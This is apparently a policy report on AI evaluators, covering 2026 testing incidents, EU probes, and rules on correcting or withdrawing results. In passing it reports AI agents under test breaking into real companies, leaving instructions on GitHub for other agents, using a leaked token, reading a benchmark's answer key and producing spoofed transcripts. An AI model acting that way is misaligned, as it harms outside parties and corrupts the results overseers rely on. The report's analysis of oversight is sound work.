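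Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the European Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing that report, adds that the Commission's AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient and had sent formal requests for information. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents.

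The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

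It is unclear whether the law covers these cases. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about how far it applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

One of the Commission's questions was whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Anthropic's July post doesn't include this information. Evaluators could easily answer the question in advance by listing the victims' countries without naming the victims, unless a country is so small that listing it would identify the victim.

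Anthropic may face an investigation after it searched for incidents, found some and published them within a week. The reported plans don't mention Google, which waited to be asked. Anthropic's openness may have had little to do with the Commission's interest, since its models did more damage than Google's, including taking data from a real company's database. But a cynical developer could still conclude that it is safer to stay quiet until asked. Regulators could weaken that incentive by reducing penalties for developers that disclose promptly.

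### What the comparison shows about credibility

The press treated AISI better than Irregular. The Record compared Irregular's post unfavorably with AISI's report, noting that AISI had named the models, counted the actions, given times and promised an independent review. In the same article, Zack Korman, who runs a security company, called Irregular's post "full of excuses", and Woodward complained that outsiders couldn't check anything in it, partly because it gave no dates and didn't name anyone responsible for the repairs.

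Irregular states twice in its post that the victims had been told, though it gives no dates. The Record wrote that Irregular hadn't said whether it had notified them, so the comparison was not entirely fair. Either the reporter missed the statements or Irregular added them later.

AISI's detailed report did not persuade everyone that its case was different from the developers' breaches. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, introduced AISI's report with "It happened again", grouping the case with the developers' breaches.

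These two cases don't show that openness earned AISI a better reputation, because they differed in other ways. AISI detected its own problem and found no lasting harm, while Irregular learned of its problem from a customer whose models had broken into real companies. AISI connected its tests to the internet on purpose. Irregular did so by accident, which looks worse for a company that sells security expertise. AISI is also government-funded and can risk annoying a developer. If Irregular had published an equally detailed report on the same day, it might still have received worse coverage. Nobody has measured trust in either organisation before and after, and the opinions of a few experts chosen by reporters are a poor substitute.

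Credibility also depends on whose opinion matters to the evaluator. OpenAI thanked Irregular in August and said it looked forward to continuing the partnership. Irregular's customers had received the details privately, so they had less reason to care about a vague public post. A legislator who hasn't seen those details can judge Irregular only by what it published. An evaluator that cares mainly about paying customers could reasonably decide that Irregular's approach worked, but one that wants to advise governments could not.

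Disclosure also cannot fully make up for a lack of competence in running the tests. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that keeping models offline during such tests was a matter of "basic control measures".

### Whether the scores need review

Public discussion was about the break-ins, but the faults that led to them could also have made test scores wrong. Neither AISI's post nor Anthropic's reports whether any score changed.

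AISI had good reason to check, because in a number of its runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. Failures in those runs are weak evidence about the model's ability. Similarly, Anthropic's models sometimes turned to real websites because they had trouble reaching the simulated target. If the target was unreachable, the run should not count as a failure.

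Unintended internet access can also raise a model's score. In an unrelated test described by ComplexDiscovery, the company Frontier Security found that the model Kimi had reached GitHub, copied the benchmark's files and read the answer key. This harmed no outsider, so a review limited to harmful runs would have missed it. The evaluator should review every run that had unintended internet access.

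AISI's runs may not have been independent of each other. One agent left accounts and files on GitHub with instructions for other agents, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. If ten of 40 attempts succeed only because they all reuse one discovery, the test contains closer to 31 independent attempts than 40, and a confidence interval calculated from 40 will be too narrow. A comparison between two developers' models is also less informative if one model used something the other left behind.

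On the day it discloses the harm, the evaluator should put a warning notice on every score from the affected tests and keep it there while it checks them. It can then clear the scores that are valid and correct or withdraw the rest. The models' own transcripts may not be enough for this check. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined in that case were spoofed, so the evaluator should compare transcripts with separate records, such as network logs, before it decides that a run was clean.

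## Who can hold evaluators to these rules

Moody's had a written rule against holding back a rating change to protect its reputation, but its committee broke that rule over an error it was embarrassed to admit. An AI evaluator's correction policy could fail in the same way. The policy is easy to follow when the mistake is a misspelt model name, but much harder when a minister has quoted the wrong score, which is when readers most need the evaluator to follow it.

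An evaluator can make its promise more believable by letting somebody else check it and impose a penalty.

| Means of enforcement | Who checks | Penalty | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own published policy | Anyone who happens to learn of the error | Embarrassment | The evaluator decides that the error isn't material |
| A contract with the developer | The developer | Lost access, or a lawsuit | The developer complains only about errors that hurt it |
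| A condition in a grant | The funder, usually at renewal | Lost funding | The funder likes the faulty result |
| A membership body | Other evaluators | Expulsion | Members avoid conflict with one another |
| Accreditation | An outside accreditor, on periodic visits | Suspension, and with it some customers | The accreditor checks procedures and misses wrong results |
| A licence | A regulator | A ban on official assessments | The regulator can't afford to lose one of a few evaluators |
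| A general law | Regulators and courts | Fines or damages | Cases take years, and fear of them discourages admissions |

A published policy is still useful, because a critic who finds a hidden error can show that the evaluator broke its own policy. But this depends on the critic finding the error, and most of the other methods have the same weakness.

Contracts with developers are the most one-sided way to enforce these rules, because a developer has no reason to enforce a correction that makes its model look worse. The contract could also give a government institute the right to demand corrections, though some developers would refuse.

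Funders are in a better position to enforce these rules. METR gets most of its funding from donations, so a large donor could require it to have a correction policy and to report each year how many results it rechecked and corrected, without waiting for a new institution or law. The donor should set this condition before it knows any results, because a funder that campaigns on AI risk may not push hard to have an alarming number corrected.

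Membership bodies rely on what their members tell them. Evaluators fill in the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist themselves, and METR answered "No" on its own even though one evaluator had talked with Anthropic about a job. The Forum could have members verify a random sample of each other's checklists, but it has only twelve members, so the organisation a member checks one year might check that member the next.

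### Accreditation and the laboratory standard

An accreditor inspects an organisation and confirms that it is competent to do a particular kind of work. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the field should build accreditation first, because clients can't tell which evaluators are competent.

Ordinary testing laboratories, such as those that check drinking water, already have a standard that covers correcting reports, ISO/IEC 17025. Under the 2017 edition, a laboratory that changes a report after issuing it must issue a separate document labelled as an amendment to the original. The laboratory must make clear what has changed and, where appropriate, give the reason. A complete new report needs its own identifier and a reference to the one it replaces.

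A laboratory that discovers faulty work must also judge how serious the fault is, including its effect on earlier results, and if necessary notify the customer and recall the work. Someone who did not do the original work must decide or approve the outcome of any complaint. METR's one-line log entry about its regularization mistake would not have met the rule on amendments, because it gave neither the old estimates nor the new ones.

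These rules would suit AI tests well, but they would need one big change, a requirement to give public notice. The standard requires laboratories to notify the customer and keep the customer's information confidential. That works when the customer is a water company that relies on the test. But an AI evaluator's customer may be the developer, who has the least reason to publicize a problem, and METR's public estimates have no customer.

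The rest of the standard suits AI evaluators less well. Accreditation usually covers named methods that the laboratory has validated, whereas an evaluator may change its harness every few months. Accreditors can give a laboratory some freedom to adapt its methods, but an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour is hard to validate in advance.

Accreditation also can't guarantee that a sound procedure gives the right answer. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish an evaluator's skill in applying a method from evidence that the method can support the claim. An accredited laboratory could have followed its own manual exactly when reviewing FrontierMath and still passed most of the faulty problems. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing proficiency tests from forensic science, in which an outside provider gives practitioners simulated cases. Where feasible, the provider would mix these cases into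 routine work so that evaluators don't know when they are being tested.

### How penalties have worked elsewhere

Sponsors have little reason to fear the large penalties for failing to report results to the American trial registry. The Food and Drug Administration can send a formal notice to a sponsor that hasn't reported its results and, if the sponsor still hasn't complied after 30 days, seek up to $10,000 a day before adjustment for inflation. But the agency sent its first such notice in 2021, 14 years after Congress created the penalty, and it has seldom, if ever, collected a fine.

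Supervisors fine rating agencies, but often too little to hurt them. In 2018, Moody's paid $15 million over its mortgage models, little more than one day's revenue for a company that took in about $4.4 billion that year. S&P faced a more painful penalty in January 2015, when it agreed to pay the SEC more than $58 million and stop rating one class of commercial mortgage securities for a year. A suspension is harder to treat as a business expense because customers go to competitors and may stay there. In the same settlement, the SEC gave S&P credit for reporting one of the problems itself.

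Inspections can fail too. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid the SEC $50 million, partly because its staff had used stolen lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised the paperwork beforehand. Anyone who inspects AI evaluators should choose reports at random and keep the choice secret.

The field has a few hundred specialists, so suspending an AI evaluator might leave nobody else to test for, say, biological risk. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a supervisor approve each evaluator for defined categories of work. The supervisor could then suspend an evaluator from testing models' hacking abilities while letting it continue its biological work.

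### AI Assurance Levels

Enforcement also depends on what an evaluator has promised. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit of a developer can support.

| Level | Typical work | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months on one system, relying heavily on what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
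| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more, with partial access to the models' internals, staff interviews and repeats of some company tests | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to every model and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
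| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, including tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 for all developers near the leading edge and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. Apollo Research's four-month placement at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but Transluce's six weeks are too short, regardless of how good the access was.

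Stating an assurance level would help evaluators distinguish errors from revisions. One sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that three weeks of testing through the ordinary interface found no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That statement would still be correct if a longer test later found the ability, but not if the grader turned out to have been rejecting working attacks.

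The plan to let findings expire automatically could make it hard to tell outdated findings from mistaken ones. An evaluator that discovers its grader was broken could wait for the developer's next update, let the finding expire, and never mention the grader. Each expiry notice should therefore give its cause, such as "the model changed" or "we made a mistake".

The paper recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation for serious violations of its standards. Developers would get a chance to point out factual errors in a draft report, but none of the paper's eight recommendations concerns correcting or withdrawing a published one. A duty to correct published reports would fit naturally among the new body's standards, but it would have to be added.

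### Independent verification organisations

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues set out a fuller system for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and the fund's administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. A separate body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and inspect their work, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access. Many of these institutions don't exist yet.

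The most useful of the proposed rules lets an evaluator report insufficient evidence as a finding. Suppose a developer refuses to hand over the logs that would show whether its monitoring works. If the evaluator can only pass or fail the system and has found no fault, it may feel pressure to pass it, and the developer gains by withholding the logs. Under this rule, the evaluator reports what passed, what failed and what it could not assess because information was missing.

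The rule would also help with withdrawals. An evaluator that finds its test was broken and can't run it again could replace "passed" with "insufficient evidence", which is more informative than removing the result and leaving nothing in its place. Nervous evaluators might use the phrase to avoid hard judgements. Kalkar and colleagues require the finding to be well supported, and it would also help to make the evaluator name the evidence that would settle the question.

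Under the proposal, an oversight body would look for faulty reports by inspecting some chosen at random, some with high stakes, and some that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each report, accept it with specified corrections, or declare it materially deficient. The evaluator would have to fix minor problems by a deadline and pay for new analysis or testing if a conclusion was unsupported. After serious or repeated faults, it would receive no new assignments and could lose its status.

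This is stronger than anything evaluators face now, but the paper does not require an evaluator that finds its own mistake to report it, or to correct or withdraw the public statement.

Making evaluators pay to repeat an assessment could encourage them to hide errors. Suppose the oversight body checks one report in ten, repeating an assessment costs $300,000, and the fine for hiding an error is $500,000. An evaluator that reports its error pays $300,000. One that hides it has a 10% chance of paying $800,000 for the fine and the repeat assessment, or $80,000 on average. The proposed fund already includes a reserve for replication and retesting. A simple remedy would be to pay for repeats from that reserve when evaluators report their own honest errors, and to charge evaluators when somebody else finds the error.

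### What the laws ask, and of whom

Current law puts most of its duties on developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Duty when a report proves wrong | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | In use, but voluntary | Update the developer's own risk report if its case for the model's safety no longer holds | Developer |
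| California's SB 53 | In force | No express duty to correct a report, but a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Developer |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July text | Not passed, and since revised | Report within seven days that a favourable finding is no longer valid | Licensed evaluator |

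Developers can use the EU's code to show that they comply with the AI Act. As Charnock and colleagues note, developers that sign it promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, although the code allows exceptions. A developer must update its risk report if, for example, it learns that its risk assessment was materially inaccurate. An evaluator's correction could therefore require the developer to update its report, but the code doesn't make evaluators send corrections.

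California's law requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but places no duties on the evaluators. Its ban on misleading statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption would protect a developer that innocently quoted a faulty score, but the developer would have trouble relying on it if it kept quoting the score after the evaluator had told it in writing about the fault. This gives evaluators another reason to send a dated message to every developer that uses a faulty result.

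The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a duty to correct. A licensed evaluator would have seven days to send a supplemental report after determining, because of new information or changes to a model, that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. A bug discovered in the evaluator's own grader would presumably count as new information. The bill would also let the government order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, and require evaluators to keep their reports and supporting materials for at least five years.

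But the duty has gaps. An evaluator that wrongly called a developer's safeguards inadequate would not have to report the error under this clause. That is partly defensible, because false reassurance is more dangerous and the developer will complain about a false alarm anyway. A worse gap is that the supplemental report goes to the government and the developer, while the duty to publish covers only the regular reports. The public could keep reading a faulty report for up to six months, until the next one was due.

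The bill might also penalise evaluators for reporting their own mistakes. The government would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The evaluator could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and that the developer had failed to fix it, unless the failure was due to a deficiency in the evaluator's own assessment. An evaluator that had wrongly passed a dangerous model could therefore lose its licence because of evidence it disclosed under the seven-day rule.

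LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the July bill as pending in committee, and the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January. Newer proposals have already overtaken it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced one in November, which is now a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that draft with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The comparison doesn't mention any duty to correct a faulty evaluation.

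The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The government would then have to correct its own mistakes, and an inspector outside the testing agency would need to check that it did. The MONITOR Act would use independent verification organisations and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Evaluators may be auditing developers before Congress decides on any of these rules. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

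### The case against early mandates

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the federal bill. But a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a September letter, published by ARI (2026), that audits must be mandatory and independent because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers licensing evaluators to writing technical standards into law, since the standards would soon be out of date.

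The most immediate objection for small evaluators is cost. If accreditation and a compliance manager cost $200,000 a year, a group with a budget of $2 million would spend a tenth of it on compliance. Large consultancies could absorb the expense, so the field might end up with fewer specialists and more paperwork. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small organisation meet the quality rules with written protocols and declarations of interest. Requiring only that evaluators correct their errors would cost even less, because an evaluator that makes no material errors would have almost nothing extra to do.

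A mandate could also cause some evaluators to lose access. The July bill would make the largest developers give licensed evaluators timely access to staff, systems and records, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing. But a developer that must give licensed evaluators access may see less reason to help others. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting voluntary testing as well.

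A duty that applied only to official assessments would miss much of what policymakers read, such as FrontierMath scores and METR's time horizons, which nobody needs a licence to produce. Extending licensing to such results would be a mistake, because it would let a government decide who may publish a test of a commercial product. Pressure to follow the rules would realistically have to come from funders, fellow evaluators and critics.

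Fear of liability is the hardest objection to answer. According to Fathom, the question of who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm is almost entirely unresolved, and this open-ended risk keeps evaluators out of the field. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors have far less money than developers and may turn down the riskiest systems, where outside testing matters most. Fear of liability can also make reports less informative. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US government agency NTIA, cites a commenter who thought that auditors should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions if they could be liable for false assurance. A report written that way would have little room for confidence intervals or for a finding of insufficient evidence.

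A correction is a written admission, which makes the fear of liability worse. Professional liability insurance may not help, because policies commonly forbid policyholders from admitting fault without the insurer's consent. An evaluator should get its insurer to agree in advance that it may publish factual corrections.

Lawmakers could address much of this problem by protecting evaluators that promptly report their own mistakes. American aviation has done this for decades. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. But NASA removes names from the reports, while an evaluator's correction has to be public, so the evaluator would still be embarrassed.

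The protection could shield AI evaluators from fines and loss of licence if they published a correction within four business days of confirming the error and told everyone they knew to be relying on the result. It should not cover invented data, hidden payments or errors the evaluator had already promised to fix. It also should not automatically cancel claims by people the error injured. Brundage and colleagues warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm, and want legal protection to depend on following good practice.

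The July bill would give evaluators more protection. Licensed evaluators would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless someone proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The immunity doesn't depend on correcting mistakes, so an evaluator that was slow to admit one would usually still be immune. Making immunity conditional on prompt correction would give evaluators a reason to admit mistakes. The licensing rule would need a matching exception so that honestly admitting a mistake didn't automatically put an evaluator out of business.
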